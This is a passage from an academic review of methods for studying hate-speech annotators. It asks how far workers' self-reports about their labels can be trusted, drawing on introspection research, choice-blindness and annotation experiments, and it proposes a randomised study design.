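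Nisbett and Wilson asked most of their participants to explain themselves, and some of their questions were impossible to answer from memory. A woman who read that the applicant had spilled coffee could not remember how she would have rated an applicant who had not. Only the researchers could measure the effect of the spill, by comparing the ratings of two groups.

Ericsson and Simon's best evidence comes from an experiment that others had cited against them. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the researchers rewarded correct placements, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule only 48.4% of the time. Their behaviour therefore seemed to be partly independent of the rules they stated. However, someone who guesses between two piles is right half the time. If people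 knew the right pile for a share *k* of the cards and guessed the rest:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718

This gives a *k* of 43.6%, close to the share of trials on which people stated the rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

This is strong evidence that the rules people state during a task match what they do, but weaker evidence about what they would have done in silence, because someone who has just stated a rule is likely to follow it. A worker who says "I only flag threats" before labelling a tweet may stick to that rule because they said it.

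Thinking aloud also misses some things. According to Ericsson and Simon, people recognise familiar things without any reportable steps, and practice makes other steps automatic too. In Study 2, P-2 mentioned a passage that "jumped out". On their model, he could report which passage stood out but not how it came to do so. Workers who have labelled thousands of tweets may therefore be least able to report how they do it.

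The interviews in Study 2 mixed the two methods. Workers talked as they labelled, but an interviewer who asks "Why did you choose that?" is asking for an explanation, even if the worker made the choice two seconds ago. The wording of the question also matters. Ericsson and Simon considered a "yes" to a leading question the weakest kind of evidence, because a person can give it without remembering anything. A worker who mentions rejection unprompted is therefore more convincing than one who agrees, when asked, that they were thinking about it.

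The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that, under their model, these are the things people can report. Both sides also expected reports to become less reliable with time. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that later explanations would be more stereotyped, so the explanation a worker gives a month after labelling should be closer to anyone else's guess about why people flag tweets.

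### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. The study used a standard task for training chatbots, in which people read two replies to the same message and select the better one. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs. After half of the choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of these ten pages, the reply was the one the person had rejected, which made 200 swaps in total.

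Participants objected to only 18 of the swaps, or 9%. Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which reply they described:

| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the reply the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Fits the reply on the screen | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
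| Too vague to fit either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The person who praised the "clear list of steps" had chosen a reply without one. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped for another option. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps.

The figure Wu emphasises, that 91% of the swaps went undetected, overstates how often people were fooled. Someone whose justification fitted their original choice may have remembered their reason and typed it without rereading the page. Others may have noticed and kept quiet, since workers on a platform have little to gain from telling a researcher that the website is broken. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Of the 129 justifications specific enough to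 classify, 42 (about a third) supported the reply the participant had not chosen.

Even so, people defended a choice they had not made at least a fifth of the time. When they did not point out the swap, their justifications were similar in length and timing to those for real choices. An interviewer therefore can't take a quick, fluent answer as a sign that an annotator's reason for a label is true.

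The result may not carry over fully to hate speech. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%, so many of the choices were probably close. People seem to notice more changes when they care about the subject. Wu cites an earlier study in which participants detected between a third and a half of the changes to their answers on moral and political questions. Workers would probably notice a reversed label on a rape threat but might miss one on a sarcastic compliment. Wu's study was also small, and all 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu used language models to classify the justifications, with some manual checking, and acknowledges that more human validation would help.

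The experiment also does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Interviewers do not usually mislead people about what they chose, but they can do so by accident, for example by misreading a spreadsheet and asking a worker to explain flagging a tweet that the worker had left alone. Showing workers their labels beside the tweets would make this less likely.

### Answers without a settled opinion

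Sometimes a worker has little to explain because they had no firm opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

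By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The figure for PluriHarms is probably too high. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them, so a difference of 15 points could be correct in those pairs. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

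In PluriHarms, the researchers found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. At that rate, the verdict would change for 26 of the 140 tweets in Study 1.

This shows how much a dataset can depend on which annotators the researcher keeps, but not that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a model. Some majority labels would change even if researchers removed the same number of people at random, especially where few people had scored each request. The difference in harm scores could also come partly from the scale. Someone who gives every dangerous request a score above 90 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone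 who clicks at random will be inconsistent and have an average score closer to the middle. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention is the whole explanation, because people who had passed attention checks were also inconsistent. But the survey by Huang and colleagues suggested that such checks miss some careless workers.

They found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. This is reassuring for research on annotator bias because, if the same is true for hate speech, unsettled opinions should mostly weaken the correlations between workers' traits and their labels rather than create false ones.

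Interviews can mislead because a person may have a good reason for each of two opposite answers. One annotator scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. An interviewer who asked about either score could have received an honest explanation and mistaken it for a stable opinion. P-3 described the same problem when he said that his mood might change his label, but few workers are likely to volunteer this.

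### Labels meant to teach the software

Workers may also depart from their usual judgement because they know what the labels are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People on Prolific responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told some of them that their answers would train an AI system they would meet in a later session.

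People who thought they were training the system rejected more unfair offers (those of $3 or less). In a second experiment, the researchers told another group that only other people would encounter the system. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to encounter it themselves, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. The published statistics imply moderate effects, with training lowering acceptance of unfair offers by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

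Participants lost little money by rejecting an offer, because they received only 5% of the money from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. Labelling a tweet more strictly or more leniently than usual can cost an annotator just as little, unless the requester rejects the work.

Another possible explanation is that people felt watched. Those in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that their answers were training AI, while the others saw neither. The picture alone may have made people insist on fairness. A group that saw the same picture with a different explanation would help separate the two effects.

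In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers reported the effect across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The researchers also invited people back and told them their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had previously trained the system still responded differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit. A worker who has labelled for AI companies for years may bring a similar habit to a study that only asks for their opinion.

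Whether workers could describe a change in how they label depends on how it comes about. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) distinguish an intuitive response to social norms from a deliberate attempt to gain something. A worker who deliberately labels leniently should be able to say so, but one who responds intuitively may believe that they labelled as usual.

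These experiments concern money, and nobody in them judged whether a text was hateful. But Study 2 suggests that some workers think about the software their labels will train. P-8 hoped that a system trained on her labels would allow some leeway for accidental offence, and a worker who has suffered online abuse might want the opposite. To measure how this affects their labels, researchers could tell half of the workers that their labels will train a moderation system and the other half that they are for a study of public opinion.

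The wording of a question can also change how people answer it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people which of two short sequences of moves in a simple driving game they preferred. The scoring rules stayed the same, but in some settings changing only the wording of the question made people's choices fit a different model of preference. Workers may likewise give different labels when asked "Is this tweet hateful?" and "Should software remove this tweet?", so an interviewer who asks about one question cannot assume that the answer explains the labels given for the other.

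### Which statements to believe

Taken together, these studies give interviewers a reason to trust some statements more than others. The examples in this table are invented, but they resemble what workers in Study 2 said:

| Statement | What the worker can know | What they may be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| "I was looking for slurs" | Where their attention was | Whether something else also affected the label |
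| "I checked the instructions again" | That they did so, which a screen recording can confirm | Whether this changed the label |
| "I was afraid they would reject it" | That they felt afraid | Whether they would otherwise have chosen differently |
| "My own views had no influence" | That they tried to set their views aside | Whether they succeeded |

The last statement is the hardest to believe. To know whether conservative views affected a label, a conservative worker would have to know how they would have read the tweet as a liberal. Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports does not cover this comparison, because it never passed through the worker's mind. Attitudes may also take effect before any deliberate thought. A worker who never notices the contempt in "Now go and make dinner" has no opinion to set aside, and can honestly report that they simply applied the instructions.

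The same caution applies when workers say their background did influence them, as some did in the fairness study by Arzberger and colleagues. A worker can know that they thought about their gender while reading a job advertisement, but not how they would have rated the advertisement without that thought.

Reports about following rules deserve more trust when the rules are explicit. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to different information, and argued that this was because they had been trained to use those weights. Workers who are given a detailed definition of hate speech, and lose money when they ignore it, are in a similar position. But interviewing them may reveal little beyond what is already in the instructions.

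This suggests a test for any interview study. Researchers could describe the task to people who have never done it, ask them to guess what workers will say about their decisions, and compare the guesses with the transcripts. If workers say they put instructions before their own opinions, and outsiders guessed they would say so, the interviews have added little evidence about whether it is true.

### Meanings and circumstances

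A defender of interviews can accept nearly all of this and reply that causes are only part of what researchers want to know. The two readers of the "lemonade" tweet could explain their disagreement by saying whether the tweet had made them think of Beyoncé's album, without observing their own mental processes. Knowing what you took a text to mean is the kind of knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson allow, and so do Ericsson and Simon.

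Statistics are a poor substitute for asking annotators how they decided. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people can interpret a word such as "helpful" differently and each apply their own interpretation consistently. They would pass every consistency check even though their answers measured different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, among other methods, to find such differences.

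Workers can also report their circumstances reliably. They know whether a requester has rejected their work, whether they keep notes on instructions and whether they had to look up a word. Researchers can often check these facts against account records or other workers' experience. P-4 said that previous tasks had "conditioned" her to look for calls to violence. She can be trusted about what those tasks required, but their effect on her later labels is her theory.

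A worker's explanation of how they decided is worth having even if it is only a theory. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can explain their own behaviour better than an outsider from a different subculture can. In their example, an 18-year-old may know that a loud band made a party better, while a 40-year-old may assume the band made it worse. Similarly, academics who have never labelled for a living may not think of earlier jobs as an influence until a worker such as P-4 mentions them.

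Workers can also misremember what they took a tweet to mean. If the interviewer mentions Beyoncé first, a worker may come to believe they had thought of her while labelling. Interviewers can reduce this risk by asking what a tweet means before they discuss its label or offer their own interpretation.

### Checking what workers say

The easiest check is to have workers label the same items again, as Harvey and colleagues recommend, preferably without warning them. A gap of several days is better than a few minutes, because workers may remember their first answer after a short gap. Repeats are more useful for estimating how stable labels are across all the workers than for judging any one of them. If a worker changes three labels out of ten, their true rate of change could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, if a worker confidently explains a label and then reverses it a week later, the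 interviewer has good reason to doubt the explanation.

The interviewer can ask workers to say whatever comes to mind as they label, then ask any "why" questions after they finish a set of tweets. Some workers should label the same tweets in silence, so the researchers can see whether talking changed the labels. It could, since just asking for an excerpt changed the labels in the web search experiment by Kutlu and colleagues.

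Researchers can also compare a worker's stated rule with their labels. Suppose a worker says they flag only threats. The researchers could check that worker's labels for ten threatening tweets and ten that are contemptuous but not threatening. If 18 of the 20 labels fit the rule, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because coin flips would do as well only about once in 5,000 attempts. But a worker who flags anything aggressive might produce almost the same labels, so the set should include politely worded threats and aggressive tweets that threaten nobody. Researchers should ask for the rule after the labelling, because a worker who states it beforehand may try to follow it.

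A stated rule can be true but incomplete. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people learned a category, wrote down their rule for it and sorted a set of test items. A week later, they and people who had never seen the task sorted the items using only the written rules. The learners' second attempt resembled the newcomers' sorting more than their own first attempt. Agreement was high throughout, but the learners had evidently known something when they first sorted the items that they had not written down. In a labelling study, a colleague could apply a worker's written rule to the tweets the worker had labelled. Any tweets they labelled differently would be good ones to discuss in the interview.

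None of these checks can show whether fear of rejection or a worker's politics changed a label. To test the effect of fear of rejection, researchers could run an experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's, telling a randomly chosen half of the workers that they will be paid regardless of their answers and the other half that payment depends on matching the expert labels. Afterwards, they could ask all the workers how much payment had affected their answers. If the two groups labelled differently but most workers said that payment had made no difference, the researchers would know how far to trust such statements in their interviews. The effect of politics is harder to test because researchers cannot assign workers' politics at random.

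## What the combined evidence can establish about annotator bias

Most mixed-methods studies of labelling include no such experiment, so their causal conclusions depend on how the researchers combine the labels with the interviews. Hettiachchi and colleagues used their interviews mainly to interpret the correlations from Study 1. The two sets of results agree on some points and seem to conflict on others. Neither study can test the researchers' most explicit explanation of how the results fit together.

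### Putting the results side by side

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of evidence is a table with one row per topic, called a joint display. The table shows gaps, such as a topic that only the interviews covered, and lets researchers check whether the results in each row agree. A harder test is to work out what the interviewees' statements predict about the labels and check whether those predictions hold.

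The results of the 2023 study fit into such a table:

| Topic | Study 1: labels from 109 workers | Study 2: nine interviews | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | With longer instructions, workers flagged more tweets, both hateful and harmless | Most workers quoted on the subject put instructions before their own opinions | Possibly, but other things changed between the phases too |
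| Attitudes | Workers with higher benevolent sexism scores flagged more tweets (0.477) | Several workers tried to keep their opinions out of the task | They seem to conflict |
| Politics | Right-leaning workers flagged more tweets than left-leaning ones | Four workers stressed free speech or wanted leeway for offensive remarks | They seem to conflict |
| Moral integrity | High scorers matched the experts less often (−0.607) | P-6 and P-8 described putting their own values first | The authors think so |
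| Pay and rejection | The terms were the same for everyone, so there is no comparison | All nine worked mainly for money, and some feared rejection | Only the interviews cover this |
| Context | Workers agreed little with one another (alpha about 0.15) | All nine found the lack of context difficult | Yes, but low agreement has many possible causes |

Agreement in a row can mean very little. The low alpha, for example, would have seemed to support almost any complaint the workers made.

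If most workers follow a definition when they have one, as P-1 said he did, their attitudes and personality should matter less in phase 2, which had the longer instructions. Instead, eight of the nine questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with flagging in phase 2 than in phase 1. For benevolent sexism, the correlation rose from 0.337 to 0.496. P-1 may still be right about himself, and the extra options in phase 2 may have strengthened the correlations by giving careless clicks more influence. But the result is a reason not to assume that other workers behave as he described.

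### Do accurate workers suppress their values?

Hettiachchi and colleagues link the two studies most explicitly when they discuss moral integrity. They argue that workers who scored high on this trait matched the experts less often because accurate labelling requires workers to suppress their own values. This would presumably be harder for people who care about acting on their principles. A scoring error may have reversed the sign of the published correlation, but the discussion here assumes that it is correct.

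The explanation should then apply only to workers who disagree with the experts, since workers who share the experts' view have nothing to suppress. Integrity should make a large difference to the accuracy of those who disagree and little difference to the accuracy of the rest. The authors could check this roughly with the data they have. Left-leaning workers agreed with the experts most, so the correlation between integrity and accuracy should be weaker among them than among right-leaning workers.

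The explanation also has to account for why workers with high integrity scores flagged more tweets (0.567). A worker might find "Now go and make dinner" rude but not hateful, while her instructions count contempt as hate speech. If she keeps to her own view out of integrity, she will leave the reply unflagged, which is the opposite of the published pattern. The explanation works only if most conflicts involve high-integrity workers flagging tweets that offend them but not the experts. P-6, who preferred to "err on the side of caution", fits this description. P-8 also said she put her values first, but she wanted more leeway for accidental offence.

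The correlation between integrity and accuracy strengthened from −0.480 in phase 1 to −0.551 in phase 2. This would fit the idea that more detailed instructions require more suppression, but with 109 workers a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

Using separate samples for labelling and interviews rules out a direct test of whether integrity scores are related to labelling against one's own opinion. The labellers have integrity scores but were not asked whether they had labelled any tweet this way, and the paper reports no integrity scores for the interviewees. Interviewing more people would not help unless they also completed the questionnaire and labelled the tweets.

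To test the explanation, researchers need each worker's integrity score, their own opinion of each tweet, and the label they gave under the instructions. They could then count how often each worker follows the instructions when the worker's opinion differs from what the instructions require. The explanation predicts that workers with high integrity will follow the instructions less often in these cases. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, collected part of this information by comparing workers' opinions on particular topics with their labels for those topics.

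To support their result, Hettiachchi and colleagues cite later work by the same team, which found that workers with strong opinions gave biased labels. However, a strong opinion is not the same as integrity. Someone can care strongly about free speech and still go along with a requester for money, while someone else may have firm principles but no view on offensive tweets.

Researchers could test the idea more directly by asking a randomly chosen half of the workers to label by their own opinion and the other half to follow a definition. Only workers in the second group would have to suppress their own opinions, so integrity should reduce accuracy mainly in that group.

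### Instructions first, but attitudes still correlate

The interviewees' emphasis on instructions is compatible with the correlations between attitudes and labels, because everyone in Study 1 received the same instructions. Suppose a new definition made every worker flag 20 percentage points more tweets. This large effect would leave the correlation between attitudes and labels unchanged, because every worker's rate would rise by the same amount. Instructions can therefore influence labels more than attitudes do, even if only attitudes explain why workers differ from one another.

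The correlations also leave much of the variation unexplained, and other influences could account for it. A correlation of 0.477 between benevolent sexism and flagging means that workers' ranking on one accounts for about 23% of the variation in their ranking on the other.

The instructions also called for opinions, because the largest category, "other hate speech", covered whatever the worker thought should count. These requesters were therefore partly looking for workers' opinions, although P-4 may have been right that most requesters are "not looking for my opinion".

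Other explanations are possible. Attitudes may affect how workers read a tweet before they apply any rule, or the interviewees may have been more conscientious than the labellers. If careless answers produced much of the correlation, the correlation isn't evidence about attitudes.

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is to accept that instructions can influence all workers while attitudes explain the differences between them, because this doesn't require us to assume that anyone was careless or mistaken. It doesn't support some interviewees' stronger claim that their opinions stay out of their labels. Only data on both the opinions and the labels of the same workers can test that.

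### Free speech and frequent flagging

P-3, P-4, P-8 and P-9 said or implied that they needed a lot of evidence before they would call a tweet hate speech. In Study 1, right-leaning workers flagged more tweets than left-leaning workers in both phases, although one might expect them to flag few because concern about censorship is common on the American right.

This conflict depends on a guess about the interviewees' politics, which the paper does not report. Many left-leaning Americans care about free speech too. If the four interviewees were left-leaning, their high thresholds would match Study 1, where left-leaning workers flagged the fewest tweets. The researchers could settle this by asking each interviewee one question about their politics.

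Even if all four were right-leaning, they might not label the way they say they do. P-3, for example, did not seem to follow his own rule when he flagged the borderline tweet.

Right-leaning workers may also have flagged more because they thought the requester wanted them to. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) provides evidence that people misjudge each other in this way. The study asked 1,590 Democrats and Republicans on Prolific to rate, from 0 to 1, to what extent short political statements counted as arguments, and then to guess how others had answered. Participants tended to exaggerate how partisan other people's ratings were.

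Another possible cause is benevolent sexism. If right-leaning workers had higher scores for it, a wish to protect women could explain their flagging without any guess about the requester. Hettiachchi and colleagues do not report scores by political group, but they have the data to compare them. If the left–right gap in flagging shrinks among workers with similar scores, benevolent sexism becomes a more likely explanation.

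### What nine interviews can show

Nine is a small number, but how much that matters depends on the claim. Suppose the nine workers were a random sample of all eligible workers, and that anyone who has a certain habit would mention it. If a share p of workers have the habit, the chance that at least one of the nine mentions it is:

1 − (1 − p)⁹

If 10% of workers have a habit, the chance that nine randomly chosen interviewees include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, so the researchers would have a 39% chance of never hearing about it.

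| Share of workers with the habit | Chance that at least one of nine mentions it | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 59 |
| 10% | 61% | 29 |
| 20% | 87% | 14 |
| 30% | 96% | 9 |

The same reasoning gives one-sided 95% limits on how common a habit can be. If none of the nine interviewees mentions it, up to 28% of workers could still have it, because at that share the chance of picking nine people without it is 0.72⁹, or about 5%. If all nine mention it, at least 72% of workers probably have it. All nine worked mainly for money and found the lack of context difficult, so under these assumptions both are probably true of at least 72% of eligible workers.

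When some but not all of the nine interviewees report something, the share of workers it applies to remains very uncertain. Hettiachchi and colleagues write that financial incentives outweighed values "for the majority", which could mean as few as five people. The two-sided 95% interval for five out of nine runs from 21% to 86% of workers. Only P-3 is quoted as saying that his mood affects his labels, and for one out of nine the interval runs from less than 1% to 48%.

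The real uncertainty is greater because the sample was not random. If the 10% of workers with a certain habit are half as likely as others to volunteer for an interview, they will make up only about 5% of volunteers. The chance of hearing about the habit in nine interviews then falls from 61% to 39%. The chance of hearing about careless clicking is probably close to zero.

Many qualitative researchers would object to this arithmetic because they use interviews to find the range of ways people understand a task, not to estimate percentages. On this view, P-4's account of how earlier tasks changed her idea of hate speech is valuable even if she is the only worker with that experience. An interviewer also learns more from nine people who think differently than from 50 who give the same answer.

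This is a good defence of small interview studies, but it does not cover all of Hettiachchi and colleagues' conclusions. "For the majority" is a claim about frequency, and the claim that pay and instructions "overshadowed" individual characteristics is about effect size. Small samples can also miss part of the range, as the arithmetic shows. Researchers can reduce that problem by deliberately choosing people who differ, but such a sample is unsuitable for estimating percentages.

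### Which claims need which evidence

Claims about annotator bias fall into four kinds, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Does the 2023 study provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason exists | Some workers follow rules they disagree with | One believable account | Yes, from P-8 |
| The reason is common | Most workers put instructions first | The same question to a large, representative sample | No |
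| It goes with certain labels | Workers high in benevolent sexism flag more tweets | Both measurements from the same workers | Yes, for these workers and tweets |
| It causes the labels | Fear of rejection changes what workers choose | Usually a randomised experiment | No |

More evidence of one kind can't replace evidence of another kind. If a hundred workers said they feared rejection, that would show that the fear is common, but not that it changes their labels. Finding that labels also differ between workers wouldn't show that fear explains the difference, because the workers who are afraid may label exactly like the others.

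Random assignment makes causal claims possible because the groups differ only by chance and by what the researchers change. If their labels then differ by more than chance can explain, the change must have caused the difference.

### Experiments on instructions and pay

The clearest test of instructions is *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023). In it, 307 people on Prolific judged from photographs whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. One group received detailed rules that allowed doorsteps of at most two centimetres and required handrails on ramps. A second group received similar rules without these details. A third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers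 were correct.

Accuracy was 85.6% with the detailed rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the instructions must have caused most or all of this difference. But a researcher had decided the correct answers by applying the detailed rules. Someone who judged that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail would be marked wrong, even if that was true. Leaving out the two details removed most of the gain in accuracy, so the rules may have helped mainly by telling people how the researcher had decided.

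The same could happen with hate speech. If workers disagree with a detailed definition, their higher "accuracy" under it partly measures how well they follow instructions.

The bonus had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. People who could earn it spent 3.14 seconds on each image instead of 2.47, so they tried harder, but they could not learn a handrail rule they had never seen through effort alone. Missing a bonus is also a weaker threat than rejection.

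A larger experiment found no clear benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people on Prolific ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure, which participants had to accept or mark as wrong. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves but presented them as the work of AI. They randomly varied whether people who marked a figure as wrong had to type in the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn an extra £0.75.

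Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Having to type a correction made people less likely to mark a figure as wrong. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). This is good evidence that a little extra work can change labels even when nobody's values are involved. An interviewer who heard only about workers' opinions would miss this cause.

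In the same study, Beck and colleagues stress that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and they call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But they measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so this is a correlation, and other differences between enthusiasts and sceptics could explain it. Their method was better than Study 1's in one respect, because they asked about attitudes a week before the task, in a separate survey whose answers the labelling could not affect.

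Few experiments of this kind use hate speech. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises one in which splitting the classification over two screens instead of one significantly changed the labels people gave, although there was no reason for the tweets or people's attitudes to differ between the groups. A follow-up analysis found that people became slightly less likely to call a text hateful or offensive as the task went on. In Study 1, flagging rose sharply between the phases. If the same drift occurred there, it would have reduced flagging, so the new instructions or the extra options are a more likely cause of the increase than progress through the task.

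### Experiments on reminders, context and suggestions

If attitudes do affect labels, a requester might try to reduce their influence by reminding workers about it. Hettiachchi and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which workers judged whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. The experimenters tried "awareness reminders" that workers' own opinions might bias them, and also asked workers to choose the label they thought most others would choose. Predicting the majority's answer led to more consistent labels, but this doesn't prove that the labels were less biased, because workers can also agree when they share a stereotype about what most people think.

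Jakobsen and colleagues measured how such predictions affected the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings. In their larger experiment, the two groups' median ratings differed by 0.15 for statements with a Democratic slant and 0.14 for those with a Republican slant. When the same people guessed the average rating of a group with equal numbers from each party, the gaps fell to 0.02 and 0.01. The researchers randomised only whether people were offered money for accurate guesses, which made no noteworthy difference. Everyone gave their own rating first, so we don't know what they would have guessed if they hadn't.

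The parties' guesses were close together but not always right. For statements with a Democratic slant, the average rating was about 0.67, but the average guess was about 0.58, partly because people expected Republicans to be harsher than they were. Averaging guesses was still more accurate than averaging people's own ratings with fewer than 19 annotators per statement, because guesses varied much less.

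This result also bears on the theory that workers label by guessing what the requester wants. If everyone in Study 1 had done this, and guesses about requesters are like guesses about the public, left-wing and right-wing workers should have given similar labels. Instead, their accuracy differed by 15 points in phase 2. Either many workers were using their own judgement, or the two groups had very different ideas about what an anonymous requester wanted.

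All nine interviewees wanted more context, but context can create bias as well as remove uncertainty. *Whose truth is it anyway* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. Participants read sentences about politics and said whether the party mentioned was for or against something, or had taken no position. The researchers randomly varied whether the sentence was clear ("Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult") or vague ("Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders"), and whether it named the party or called it "X".

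Vague sentences made people much more likely to see a position that the words did not state. In an exploratory analysis, vague wording reduced correct answers by 45 percentage points when the party's name was visible and by 30 when it was hidden. Participants' own ideology mattered less than the text and the party's name. Its effect was small and did not go in the same direction in both countries.

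Whether people were wrong to use the party's name depends on the purpose of the labels. Someone who knows that Republicans favour stricter immigration rules may have a better reading of the vague sentence than the official answer. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues found a similar trade-off when people labelled political positions on Twitter. Too little context made the labels noisy, while very strong context could outweigh everything else. In a hate speech task, workers who learn that a sneering reply came from the recipient's sister will probably be right to label it differently. They might also change the label after learning how the recipient votes, but with much less justification.

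Suggested labels strongly affect how people label, even on subjective tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community conversations on subjects such as vaccination, some with labels suggested by a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They also took longer, partly because they had to rate the suggestions, and generally felt more confident in their answers. An interviewer would therefore have been wrong to treat their confidence as a sign of independent judgement.

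### A stronger study

These experiments suggest how to improve on the 2023 study. A new version would have to run on Prolific or a similar platform, because Mechanical Turk has closed. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists 12 questions for requesters to ask about a task, including whether workers have a financial reason to prefer one answer and whether they might suspect that they won't be paid. Both questions apply to hate speech labelling, so payment is a good factor to vary in an experiment, along with instructions.

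Researchers could randomly assign workers to short or detailed instructions, with "hate speech" and "not hate speech" as the only options in both cases. They could also randomly assign the payment terms. Everyone would receive a fair basic wage. Half would get a guaranteed extra £3, while the others would get it only if at least eight of ten randomly selected labels matched the experts'. This would imitate the pay workers lose when their work is rejected, but not the damage to their approval rate.

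Draws and colleagues warn that workers who doubt they will be paid may abandon a task early. If careless workers quit more often when payment is uncertain, the remaining workers would look more accurate even if the uncertainty had not changed anyone's labels. The researchers should therefore record who leaves each group and when.

About 500 workers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in flagging between the two payment groups, if flagging varies as much between workers as it did in Study 1. The same 500 could also test the instructions. Detecting whether payment changes the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning workers by five points would take about 2,000 workers, with equal numbers on each side. With only 500, the same chance of detection would require a change of about ten points.

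The questionnaires should come in a separate survey a week before the labelling task. When Beck and colleagues did this, only 39% of those invited completed the later task, so the researchers would need about 1,300 survey respondents to get 500 labellers. Half of the tweets should be ones that experts consider hateful, so that flagging more tweets does not automatically lower accuracy.

A week after the main task, workers would label some of the tweets again under the same instructions, without knowing that these were repeats. They would then give their own opinion of each tweet and guess what the requester would have chosen. The researchers could use these answers to test the value-suppression explanation and check whether conservatives expect requesters to flag more. Asking for opinions last would keep the questions from affecting the labels, though some workers might still adjust their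 opinions to match labels they remember.

The effect of workers' politics remains difficult to establish because researchers cannot assign political views, but they can vary details that might provoke a partisan reaction. For example, they could invent two profiles for the woman who received a tweet, one as a conservative journalist and one as a progressive journalist, and show each worker one at random. If the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning workers' labels depends on the profile, partisan feeling about the target is affecting the labels. If the gap stays the same, a general difference in thresholds becomes more likely. Researchers should tell workers afterwards that the profiles were invented.

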